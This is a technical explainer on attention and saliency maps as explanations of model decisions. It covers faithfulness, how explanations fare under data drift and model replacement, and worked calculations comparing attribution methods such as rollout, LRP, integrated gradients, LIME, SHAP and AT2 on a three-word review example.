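# Attention and saliency maps as explanations of model decisions, and how they hold up when conditions change

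## What attention maps show and what a faithful explanation is

An attention map or saliency map is a set of scores for a machine-learning model's input, one for each word of a text or region of an image. A colour scale turns the scores into a heat map. Any procedure that produces such scores is an attribution method. Developers often display the map next to the model's output as the reason for that output. For example, a radiologist who sees the finding "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) beside an X-ray with a warm-coloured patch can use the patch to judge whether the finding is based on the lung or on something irrelevant.

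Since the late 2010s, researchers have disputed whether attention scores explain a model's decisions. Another question is whether the maps, and the advice people draw from them, get worse over time once a model is in use, as the data shift or developers replace the model.

### Attention in one sentence

A small classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative might receive the review "slow but wonderful film". The first part of the network, the encoder, turns each word into a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. A second, smaller part uses these vectors to compute one score per word, which might be 1, 0, 2 and 0. In a step called softmax, the network raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which makes the final values positive and makes them sum to one. After rounding, "slow" gets 0.22, "but" 0.08, "wonderful" 0.61 and "film" 0.08.

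These are the attention weights. The network multiplies each word's vector *h* by its weight and adds up the results:

*c* = 0.22 *h*(slow) + 0.08 *h*(but) + 0.61 *h*(wonderful) + 0.08 *h*(film)

The last part of the network computes the probability of "positive" only from the mixture *c*. An attention map colours each word by its weight, and here "wonderful" has the darkest shade.

The prediction depends on the attention weights, so people read such a map as a reason for it, but a word's weight does not fully show how that word affected the prediction. Encoders usually blend each word with its neighbours, so the vector at the position of "wonderful", weighted 0.61, may also carry a good deal of "slow" and "but". A weight also determines only how much of a vector enters the mixture, not what the last part of the network does with it, so a vector with a small weight can decide the prediction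 while one with a large weight barely changes it. Transformers, the design behind current language models, are more complicated because they contain many sets of such weights, called heads, stacked in layers.

### Where the maps came from

The practice of reading attention weights began in machine translation. Earlier translation networks encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced a network that computes a new weighted mixture of the source words for each word of the translation. With training sentences of up to 50 words, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 17.82 to 26.75.

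The attention weights were a by-product, and Bahdanau and colleagues plotted them as a grid with the English words along one side and the French along the other. For "European Economic Area", the weight for the French word "zone" correctly fell on "Area", two words further on. For the article in "l'homme", the weight was spread over both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of a French article depends on the noun. They concluded that the grid shows which source positions mattered more for each translated word. The published grids cover only four sentences, and the evidence for them is that the alignments match what a bilingual reader would expect. That check is reasonable in translation, where a reader can compare two texts, but a sentiment classifier outputs a single label, so there is no second text to compare with the input.

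In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to images. Their network wrote captions word by word, and for each word it computed weights, again summing to one, over a 14 by 14 grid of image locations. To display the weights, they enlarged the grid sixteenfold and blurred it, which produces the soft glowing patches. They presented the maps as "an extra layer of interpretability" and used them to examine mistakes, such as a caption about a woman holding a clock. As evidence for the maps, they reported that these corresponded very strongly with human intuition. The translation work offered the same kind of evidence, but there is no agreed alignment between a photograph and a caption.

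Gradient saliency maps are a little older and instead show which pixels would change the score for a class the most if altered slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) described them in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. In a linear model, each pixel's effect on the score is given by a fixed coefficient. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear approximation works well enough close to one particular image. Its coefficients are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels, and the map shows the size of these derivatives. One backward pass computes all of them, and the method works on networks without attention weights. Simonyan and colleagues credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique from 2010.

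They also used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error of 46.4 percent was respectable for a network trained only on image labels, though the winner's was 29.9 percent. But a map can locate an object without showing what the score depended on, and a localisation test can miss that failure.

Later hybrid methods combine attention weights or a saliency map with another signal, such as gradients or the model's confidence. Scaled attention, for example, multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. This partly corrects for the fact that an attention weight alone does not measure how much the output responds to it.

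### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave the field its usual terms for judging explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. Jacovi and Goldberg warn of a case in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she believes shows the model's actual basis for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, she may be worse off than with no explanation.

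A saliency map can look right and still be wrong about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, to a trained image network and a photograph of a junco, a small songbird. The map outlined the bird neatly. They then replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, until none were left. The map did not change. A network with random weights cannot recognise a junco, so the outline cannot explain why the trained network did. The map resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no model. Plain gradient maps did change in the same test, so the problem is with Guided Backpropagation and related methods.

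A heat map can also look wrong and still be faithful. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an image classifier of a type older than deep networks, with excellent test accuracy on horses. For some horse photographs, its heat map highlighted the lower left corner, where there was a source tag and no horse. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection carried this line of text. Anyone judging the map by eye would have marked it down, but editing the images showed that it was right. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's decision for "horse" weakened considerably, and when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the output changed from "car" to "horse". They also trained a deep network for the same task. Its heat map highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the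 tag left its decision virtually unchanged.

This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model. They also rule out testing faithfulness by how well people perform with explanations, and illustrate why with a hypothetical system. It highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

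A heat map can be treated as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others, which one can test without human judgement by deleting the high-scoring parts and seeing whether the output changes. Every method fails such a test on some inputs, because an explanation is a simplification and loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg noticed a run of papers that each found a counterexample and declared a method unfaithful, including some in the dispute over attention between Jain and Wallace on one side and Wiegreffe and Pinter on the other. They thought this was unproductive and proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or faithful for one group of similar inputs and poor for another. They left it to the field to work out how much faithfulness is enough, and this gap matters because a hospital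 or a bank has to set a threshold.

The graded view also makes it meaningful to talk about decay, because a method that counts as unfaithful after one counterexample cannot become any less faithful. If faithfulness varies across neighbourhoods of inputs, then a change in which inputs arrive could raise or lower it even if the model stays the same.

### What can change

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the relation between inputs and correct labels stays the same. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, looked for covariate shift in payment data, using the earliest 60 percent of transactions for training and splitting the rest into four consecutive windows. Depending on the window, 54 to 70 percent of the 376 input features were distributed differently than in the training period, but two statistical tests detected no change in the relation between features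 and fraud. Real data probably never fit the definition exactly. In this case, the tests could have missed a change, and the share of fraudulent transactions varied between 3.1 and 4.3 percent.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct labels. Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, give the example of the word "mouse", which can mean the animal or the computer accessory. A topic classifier that learned the word from articles about wildlife will misfile articles about hardware. Their other example, "covidiot", did not exist before the pandemic, and strictly speaking a new word is a change in the inputs. Zhao and colleagues call both concept drift because they use the term for any change over time. Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, use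 it about as broadly, for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. A result "under concept drift" may therefore concern covariate shift, or a mixture of covariate shift and concept drift in the narrower sense.

Model replacement means that the developer retrains the model or swaps in another. Meyer, Ley and colleagues, in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, imagine a loan applicant who learns that her low income was the main reason for a refusal. While she works to raise it, the lender updates the model, and her credit score becomes the main factor. Developers usually retrain because the data have shifted, but replacement can change explanations even when the data stay the same. Earlier work that Meyer and colleagues cite found that changing only the random starting point for training led to different explanations.

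These changes affect a map in different ways. If the model stays the same, concept drift alone cannot alter the map of a given input, because the same input yields the same output and the same map, apart from some variation in methods that use random samples. The drift changes whether the output is correct, but faithfulness does not depend on that. A faithful map of a wrong prediction shows what the prediction depended on. Covariate shift can change a method's average faithfulness, since the model now handles other inputs. After the model is replaced, a map has to be faithful to the new model.

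### Three versions of the decay claim

Now take the claim that recommendations from hybrid methods decay. The word "recommendation" could refer to the map itself, to a rule for acting on maps, or to advice that somebody wrote down before the change. That gives three claims one can test:

- (a) A map computed freshly on changed data is less faithful.
- (b) A rule for acting on maps, learned in one place, fails in another.
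- (c) An explanation or piece of advice kept from before the change no longer fits.

To test (a), one compares a new map with the model it describes. Zhao and colleagues did this for text classifiers, using test data from the training period and from two later periods. They measured how the predicted probability changed as they removed words from the text, without using the correct labels. Faithfulness fell for some methods and rose for others, and scaled attention, a hybrid method, held up best.

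A test of (b) does need correct labels. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, fitted a rule for spotting a classifier's errors at one American hospital. The rule combined the classifier's confidence with a measure of how far the saliency map was concentrated on the chest. At that hospital, for one of their two classifiers, concentrated maps went with slightly more errors at a given level of confidence, so the rule treated concentration as a sign of error. In radiographs from two hospitals in Hanoi, concentration went with correct findings. There the rule detected false alarms a little less well with the map than without it, a loss of 0.023 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study shows how such a rule can fail at a new hospital, but it doesn't test whether rules become less accurate over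 time.

For (c), researchers test an old explanation against the new model. Kostrzewa and colleagues worked with counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to be different about a case for the decision to change. Such a statement is called algorithmic recourse when it is given to a person as advice. They froze the advice, kept updating the classifier on artificial data whose decision boundary slowly moved, and found that the advice rapidly lost its validity. Ozechi tested explanations from an earlier fraud detector on retrained ones. The old explanations kept much of their relevance but were consistently less faithful than new ones, and the gap did not widen from window to window. The word "decay" does not fit this result well, because it suggests a steady decline rather than a loss that arrives with each replacement and then stays level. Neither experiment involved attention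 or a hybrid method, so for hybrids this evidence is indirect.

These results are logically independent, so they should not be pooled as support for one general worry. Suppose the lender's old model based its decisions on income and the new one bases them on credit score. A faithful method will report income before the update and credit score after it. The applicant's advice is then out of date, so (c) is true, but (a) is false. In this case the advice is out of date because the method is faithful, since a method that gave the same answer for both models would have been wrong about one of them.

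Likewise, (b) can be true while every map is faithful, because a rule for catching errors relies on how maps relate to correct answers, whereas faithfulness is about how they relate to the model's outputs. Such a rule can also work when the maps are not faithful at all. With the invented system that highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, the rule "distrust punctuation" would work at any hospital or bank where the system kept behaving that way. And if the model stays fixed while the inputs shift, this year's maps may be poor, as in (a), while last year's saved maps remain as good as when they were computed.

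These problems need different remedies. The remedy for stale advice is to recompute explanations after each update. That would not have helped the rule in Hanoi, where the maps were already fresh. The rule needed local labels, and even after Chapagai and colleagues refitted it with them, the map did not reliably help to spot false alarms. If fresh maps become less faithful, neither step helps, and the developer has to find a method that works on the new inputs or stop showing the maps.

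## How attention and saliency maps are computed

Most methods combine the same few quantities from inside the network in different ways. The differences are easiest to see in an example simple enough to work out by hand.

Take a review of three words, "film", "charming" and "overlong", and a classifier whose score is positive for a good review and negative for a bad one. The classifier has a single attention head, with weights of 0.7 for "film", 0.2 for "charming" and 0.1 for "overlong". Each word also has a value, which is what the score would be if that word had all the weight. The values are 0.1, 2.0 and −3.0. The score is the weighted sum:

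0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.1 × (−3.0) = 0.07 + 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.17

Each of the three terms is one word's contribution. "Film" is by far the darkest word on an attention map, but its contribution is the smallest in absolute value.

### The attention formula

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector *x* for each of them. An image transformer does the same with square patches. An attention head multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight with which position *i* draws on position *j* is

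αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where *d* is the number of entries in a query. This is the softmax step from the earlier film review, with scores that measure how well a query matches a key. Scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 would produce the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The head's output at position *i* is

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where f(x) is the value vector after multiplication by one more learned matrix.

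A raw attention map shows the weights α but not f, which depends on different matrices from the queries and keys. In a classifier, the map usually shows the weights at a marker token that developers add to every input, because the last layer computes the class from that token's vector. The map requires no extra computation, since the network computes the weights anyway.

### Vector length and attention sinks

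One fix is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed this norm-weighted attention, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖. For the three words, whose values are single numbers, it gives 0.40 for "charming", 0.30 for "overlong" and 0.07 for "film". The order now matches the size of their contributions. Because a length cannot be negative, the map does not show that "overlong" counted against the film. In a real network, a long vector may also point in a direction that later layers do not use.

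Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Full stops, commas and the paragraph separator had very large weights, but their vectors tended to be short where the weights were large. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The large weights and short vectors largely cancelled out, so the separator added little to the output.

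An attention sink is a token that receives a large weight regardless of its content. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head cannot give every token a weight of zero when the text contains nothing relevant. It can get nearly the same result by putting most of the weight on a token with a short value vector. Researchers had guessed that BERT uses the separator token this way, and the separator's short value vectors support that. In language models that generate text from left to right, the sink is usually the first token. Each position in these models can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the first token is the only one available to all of them.

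Suppose the review starts with a marker whose value is 0 and whose weight is 0.9. The word weights now add up to only 0.1, so they fall to 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01, and the score falls to 0.017. The attention map now shows little besides the marker. Leaving out the marker and rescaling the other weights would restore the old map but hide that this head did almost nothing.

### Many heads and layers

BERT has 144 heads, and each produces its own map. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows the maps of three heads in Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, as it answers a question about the shortest field goal in a report on an American football game. One head had high weights on "27", "21" and "25", the distances of the kicker's three field goals, while the other two had high weights on seemingly unrelated parts of the report. Anyone who shows a single head's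 map has to choose which head, and someone looking for a plausible map will probably find one among so many. Averaging over all heads avoids that choice, but it counts a head that hardly affects the output as much as one that determines it.

Stacked layers cause a different problem, because each one mixes the words' vectors further. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. In the examples they plotted, the raw attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer. They attributed this to the mixing, which may leave all the vectors with similar information by that point.

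Their attention rollout traces the weights back to the input words. A transformer layer adds the output of attention to the vector that was already at that position, a shortcut known as a residual or skip connection. Rollout therefore treats each layer as half attention and half copy:

Â = ½ A + ½ I

Here A is the matrix of the layer's attention weights, averaged over its heads, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every position unchanged. Multiplying the resulting matrices for all layers gives the rollout scores. Each score is the sum of the strengths of all paths from an input word to an output position, where a path's strength is the product of the weights along it.

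Adding a second layer below the one in the example shows the effect. In the top layer, the classifier's marker token attends to "film", "charming" and "overlong" with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. After halving, these become 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05, and 0.5 stays with the marker. In the lower layer, "film" attends to "charming" with a weight of 0.8 and to itself with 0.2, while the other positions attend only to themselves. After halving, the vector at "film" counts as 0.6 "film" and 0.4 "charming". Rollout gives "film" 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21 and "charming" 0.10 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.24, while "overlong" stays at 0.05. "Charming" now scores higher than "film" because much of what the top layer took from the position of "film" came from "charming".

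Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest possible flow between the output and each word. A path's strength is then its smallest weight, not the product of its weights. For the same two layers, flow gives 0.35, 0.45 and 0.05. Flow takes much more computation than rollout. By Abnar and Zuidema's formulas, doubling the length of the text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. *AtMan* (2023), which presents a method of perturbing attention in large models, rejected flow as too computationally intensive for such models.

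Rollout corrects for mixing but still uses only attention weights. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) note in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* that it leaves out the value vectors and their output matrix, the normalisation steps, and the feed-forward sublayers that transform each position between attention steps. Rollout also assumes an equal split between attention and copy instead of measuring it. Its scores have no sign, so they don't show whether a word supported or opposed the prediction. In one of Abnar and Zuidema's test sentences, the subject is "article", and the plural noun "systems" could mislead the model. The model correctly predicted a singular verb, but rollout gave both nouns relatively high scores.

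Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout gives the same map for every class, because rollout's formula doesn't include the class. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the maps for "dog" and "cat" would be identical.

The maps for different output positions can also become more alike with depth. Biccari and colleagues measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between two rows of the rollout matrix. When it is close to zero, all rows are nearly the same, so the map hardly depends on which position is being explained. In their transformers, trained to predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, the rows grew more alike with each layer. Multiplying matrices of this kind tends to make the rows alike, so their similarity is not in itself a sign that the model has learned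 anything. Biccari and colleagues use rollout to describe how attention spreads through a network and explicitly do not treat it as a faithful explanation. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) is more favourable, treating rollout as the closest available reading of how a vision transformer routes information. That may be right, but routing alone does not determine the score.

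### Attention multiplied by gradients

Scaled attention brings in the output by multiplying each weight by its gradient:

αᵢ × ∂s/∂αᵢ

If the weight of "film" rises slightly while the others stay fixed, the score rises by 0.1 times that increase. The gradient for each word is therefore its value. Scaled attention multiplies each weight by its gradient, giving 0.07, 0.40 and −0.30, which are the exact contributions because the example's score is a plain weighted sum. In a deep network, the product is an estimate that holds for small changes. The gradient is also computed as if each weight could change alone, although under softmax one weight can rise only if others fall.

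Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, extended this product to many heads and layers, including models that combine text with images. For each layer they compute

Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

where ∇A holds the gradients of the chosen class's score, ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry, and ⁺ replaces negative results with zero. A relevance table R starts as the identity matrix. Going up through the layers, the method updates it by

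R ← R + Ā · R

and the row of R for the marker token becomes the map. As in rollout, the multiplication accounts for mixing in lower layers, and the addition accounts for the residual connection.

For the single head of the example, the words receive 0.07, 0.40 and 0. "Overlong" gets the same zero as a word with no effect, although it is the main reason the score is so low. Finding its effect requires computing the map for the opposite class. The gradients of a score for "bad review" have the opposite signs, so the map becomes 0, 0 and 0.30. The rule also discards negative products before averaging across heads, which can change the result. If one head's product for a word is 0.4 and another's is −0.4, the rule gives 0.2, while a plain average would give 0.

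A variant averages the gradient over a range of weights. *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (2020) raises the weights from zero to their actual values and integrates the gradient along the way. The averaging matters when the score responds unevenly to a weight. In the three-word example the score responds evenly, so the variant again gives the contributions.

### Relevance propagation

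Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the model's output score and divides it among the inputs of the last layer, then divides each share among the inputs of the layer below, and so on down to the words or pixels. The total stays the same in every layer, a property called conservation. In a layer that sums its inputs, each input gets a share in proportion to what it added, so if three inputs added 0.07, 0.40 and −0.30 to give a score of 0.17, those amounts are their shares.

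Other layers need their own rules. For nonlinear activation functions, which turn a number *z* into g(z), *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the identity rule, which passes the relevance down unchanged. For example, tanh outputs 0.995 at *z* = 3, but its curve is almost flat there, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives only 0.03, while the identity rule passes on the whole 0.995.

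Attention is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the weights and the values. Attributing the score to the weights gives them 0.17 in total, and attributing it to the values in the same way gives them another 0.17, which doubles the total. Chefer and colleagues proved in their 2020 paper that this propagation rule does not generally conserve relevance through a matrix multiplication. They rescale the two shares to restore the original total. In the example, this halves both shares, so the words receive 0.035, 0.20 and −0.15 through their values, and the other half goes to the weights and from there to the queries and keys.

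Relevance scores can become very large at residual connections even when their total is correct. Chefer and colleagues give the example of two inputs, eᵃ and 1 − eᵃ, which always add up to 1. For *a* = 10, their relevance is about 22,026 and −22,025. A map coloured by such numbers would be useless, so the 2020 method rescales them to keep them within bounds. It then multiplies the relevance of each attention weight by that weight's gradient, drops negative results and averages over heads. The 2021 rule has the same form but uses the attention weights themselves instead of their relevance, which makes it much easier to implement.

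AttnLRP, published by Achtibat and colleagues in 2024, extends LRP to attention and normalisation layers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) restates it compactly as

R(x) = x ⊙ ∇̃s

where ∇̃s is a gradient that the software computes with altered rules at activation functions, attention and normalisation. For the activation above, the altered rule would use the ratio g(z)/z where the ordinary gradient uses the slope. One backward pass through the network is enough, so the method costs about as much as a plain gradient.

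Relevance propagation takes programming work because someone has to write a rule for each type of layer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that early versions for transformers left out the feed-forward blocks. To avoid rewriting every model, *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs relevance propagation over the graph of elementary operations that deep-learning software builds to compute gradients. This still requires rules for the operations, but not for whole architectures.

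### What happens when a word is removed

Unlike these calculations, masking removes a word from the review. The head can no longer use that word, and the remaining weights grow in proportion until they sum to one. Without "film", the weights of "charming" and "overlong" become 0.667 and 0.333, and the score is 0.333. Without "charming" the score is −0.288, and without "overlong" it is 0.522.

The result for "film" is odd at first sight. Its contribution was positive, yet the score rises from 0.17 to 0.333 when it is gone. A little algebra explains it. For a word with weight α and value *v*, masking lowers the score *s* by

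α (v − s) / (1 − α)

The score is the weighted average of all the values, so masking a word raises the score if the word's value is below it and lowers the score if the value is above it. "Film" has a value of 0.1, slightly below the score of 0.17, so it lowered the average even though it added a small positive amount. The attention sink contributed exactly zero, but masking it raises the score from 0.017 to 0.17 because its weight goes back to the words.

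A word's importance therefore depends on what is being measured. Its contribution is how much it added to the score, given the weights the model used. Masking the word shows what the model would have done without it. Raw attention measures only how much the score would change if the word's value changed slightly while the weights stayed fixed.

Huang and Chan (2026) make almost the same distinction when they test maps in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. Under what they call fixed routing, they change the input but keep the attention weights from the original run. Under dynamic routing, the model computes new weights for the changed input. A method that does well under one protocol can do worse under the other even when both tests are run correctly, so a claim that a map is faithful should state which protocol was used.

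### Gradients, masks and surrogates without attention

Many attribution methods do not use attention weights. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) argues that a developer who wants to know which words mattered should use these methods. Attention weights describe a single point in the computation, while a gradient with respect to the input covers the whole path from word to output. However, a plain gradient map measures only how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, not how much the input contributed.

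Input-times-gradient is a step towards the contribution. It multiplies the gradient by the word's own vector:

∇ₓᵢ s · xᵢ

If we treat the three values as the inputs and hold the attention weights fixed, the gradients are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and multiplying each gradient by its value gives the same contributions as before. In a full network, the words also affect the attention weights, and the gradient includes that effect.

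Integrated gradients accounts for inputs that fall on the flat parts of curves like tanh, where the gradient is near zero. It starts from a neutral baseline, such as vectors of zeros, and moves to the real input in *m* small steps. It then averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between input and baseline. For tanh with a baseline of 0 and an input of 3, this gives 0.995, the same as the identity rule. The method takes *m* backward passes, compared with one for input-times-gradient, and a different baseline can produce a different map.

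Grad-CAM is the usual method for convolutional image networks, which produce a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. It averages the gradient of the class score over all positions in each feature map and uses that average as the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative sums to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. If the three values formed one small feature map, the average gradient would be 0.333 and the result 0.033, 0.667 and 0. The averaging erases the differences between the attention weights. This is harmless only in networks that themselves average over positions, where the map before clipping accounts for the class score up to a constant. Score-CAM is a hybrid that replaces the gradient with the model's confidence. It masks the image with each feature map, runs the network on the masked image and uses the resulting score as that map's weight.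 This needs a forward pass for every feature map, often hundreds.

LIME and SHAP use only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME removes random subsets of the input, records the output each time, and fits a linear formula whose coefficients, one per word, form the map. The fit gives more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe this family as surrogate models, because the formula approximates the network near one input. A three-word input has only eight subsets, so LIME can try them all. If the score is 0 when no words are left and every subset has equal weight, the coefficients are 0.29, 1.55 and −1.35.

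SHAP estimates Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players. A word's Shapley value is the change in score when that word is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the words one at a time. For the three words, with the weights rescaled each time, the values are 0.18, 1.45 and −1.46, which add up to the score of 0.17. "Film" again has a positive value, although masking it from the full review raised the score, because SHAP also counts the case where "film" is added to "overlong" alone and weakens its effect. An exact calculation needs 2ⁿ runs for *n* words, so in practice SHAP uses a sample of the possible word combinations. *AtMan* estimates that LIME and SHAP need several hundred thousand runs in its setting, which is impractical with large language models.

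### Methods for large language models

A language model makes a new prediction for every token it writes, so a map for one answer may require hundreds of attributions. Recent methods try to reduce that cost by reusing attention weights, and the most direct one learns which heads to use. Attribution with Attention, or AT2, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, gives each head a coefficient θ and scores a part of the input by

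Σ over layers ℓ and heads h of θₗₕ × (attention of head h in layer ℓ to that part)

AT2 learns its coefficients from 2,000 example texts. It runs the model 32 times on each text, masking a random half of the tokens each time, for a total of about 64,000 forward passes. It then adjusts the coefficients so that the summed scores predict the change in the probability of the original answer as closely as possible. The masking blocks attention to the masked tokens in all layers, so AT2 learns to estimate the effect of removing tokens rather than their contributions.

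Once the coefficients had been learned, computing a new map on Llama-3.1-8B took less than half the time of one forward pass, even when the software had to recompute the attention weights. In removal tests, the maps did about as well as surrogate models fitted separately to each example, which need at least 32 passes each. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. But the coefficients are specific to one model, so a developer who replaces the model has to learn them again.

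AT2 still uses only attention weights. In the single-head example, its scores would be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 times the same coefficient, so "film" would rank first whenever that coefficient was positive. AT2 can improve on raw attention only because heads differ, which allows larger coefficients for heads whose weights happen to track the effect of removing a token. Within one head, it cannot distinguish tokens that counted for an answer from those that counted against it.

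Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM includes the values. At each step of writing, it computes the gradient of the next token's score with respect to the output of the attention layer, which shows which entries of that output matter. The score for input token *i* in a layer is

Hᵢ = max(0, Σ over entries c of wᶜ λᵢ vᵢᶜ)

where wᶜ is the gradient for entry *c*, vᵢᶜ the corresponding entry of the token's value vector and λᵢ the token's weight. With ordinary attention weights, this would give the three words 0.07, 0.40 and 0. Huang and Chan find softmax weights too sharply peaked, so they rescale the query-key scores to run from 0 to 1. The scores 1.95, 0.69 and 0 become 1, 0.36 and 0, and the words receive 0.10, 0.71 and 0. This rescaling always gives the worst-matching token a weight of zero, no matter how large its value is. "Overlong" would therefore vanish even from a map for the class "bad review",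 in which it should come first.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns a score for each component of the network, such as an attention head or a feed-forward block, rather than for each input word. In every training step, it draws a random budget *k* and turns the scores into a soft mask whose entries sum to *k*. With three heads scored 2, 0 and −2 and a budget of one, the mask is 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. The lower a component's mask value, the more the method replaces its activity with its activity on a contrasting input. Training then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because the budget varies, the result is a ranking in which each smaller set of components is contained in the larger ones. The method mostly shows which parts of a model a task depends on, so a user asking about a single sentence needs a different tool. Arora and colleagues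 also prove that the first training step amounts to a form of input-times-gradient, so learned masks and gradient methods overlap.

### Cost and access

The table lists each method's scores for "film", "charming" and "overlong", and what the method requires. A forward pass is one run of the model. A backward pass computes gradients, which takes longer and needs more memory.

| Method | Film | Charming | Overlong | Cost of one map | Access needed |
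|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | one forward pass | attention weights |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.30 | one forward pass | weights and value vectors |
| Rollout, one layer | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | one forward pass and matrix products | weights of all layers |
| Scaled attention | 0.07 | 0.40 | −0.30 | one forward, one backward | weights and gradients |
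| 2021 rule of Chefer and colleagues | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0 | one forward, one backward | weights and gradients of all layers |
| Relevance propagation, share of the values | 0.035 | 0.20 | −0.15 | one forward, one altered backward | all internals, a rule for each operation |
| Input-times-gradient, fixed weights | 0.07 | 0.40 | −0.30 | one forward, one backward | gradients |
| Integrated gradients, fixed weights | 0.07 | 0.40 | −0.30 | *m* forward, *m* backward | gradients |
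| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0 | one forward, one backward | feature maps and gradients of one layer |
| Masking each word, fall in score | −0.16 | 0.46 | −0.35 | *n* + 1 forward passes | outputs, or attention masks |
| LIME, all subsets equal | 0.29 | 1.55 | −1.35 | many forward passes | outputs |
| SHAP | 0.18 | 1.45 | −1.46 | up to 2ⁿ forward passes | outputs |
| AT2, one head | 0.7 θ | 0.2 θ | 0.1 θ | under half a forward pass, after about 64,000 for training | weights or hidden states |
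| Grad-ELLM | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0 | gradients for each token written | weights, values and gradients |

Access to the model often determines which explanation method is used, before accuracy is considered. A hospital that buys a closed diagnostic system, or a company that uses a language model over the internet, usually sees only the model's outputs. It can delete parts of the input and run the model again, so it can use LIME, SHAP and simple deletion if the outputs include probabilities. Explanations that use attention or gradients have to come from the supplier.

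Even with full access to a model, software may have to recompute the attention weights from the hidden vectors, because fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store the complete table of weights. Gradient methods don't need saved attention weights, and Bastings and Filippova note that computing the gradient for the input words takes one line of code in a common framework.

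## What can be proved about attention and attribution

Some theorems about attention and attribution hold for every network of a given form, whatever its training data. Others show only that a network with misleading attention or attributions exists, not that anyone would train one.

### Different weights, same output

Suppose the attention head from the three-word review had given "film" a weight of 0.100, "charming" 0.572 and "overlong" 0.328. The score would still be

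0.100 × 0.1 + 0.572 × 2.0 + 0.328 × (−3.0) = 0.17

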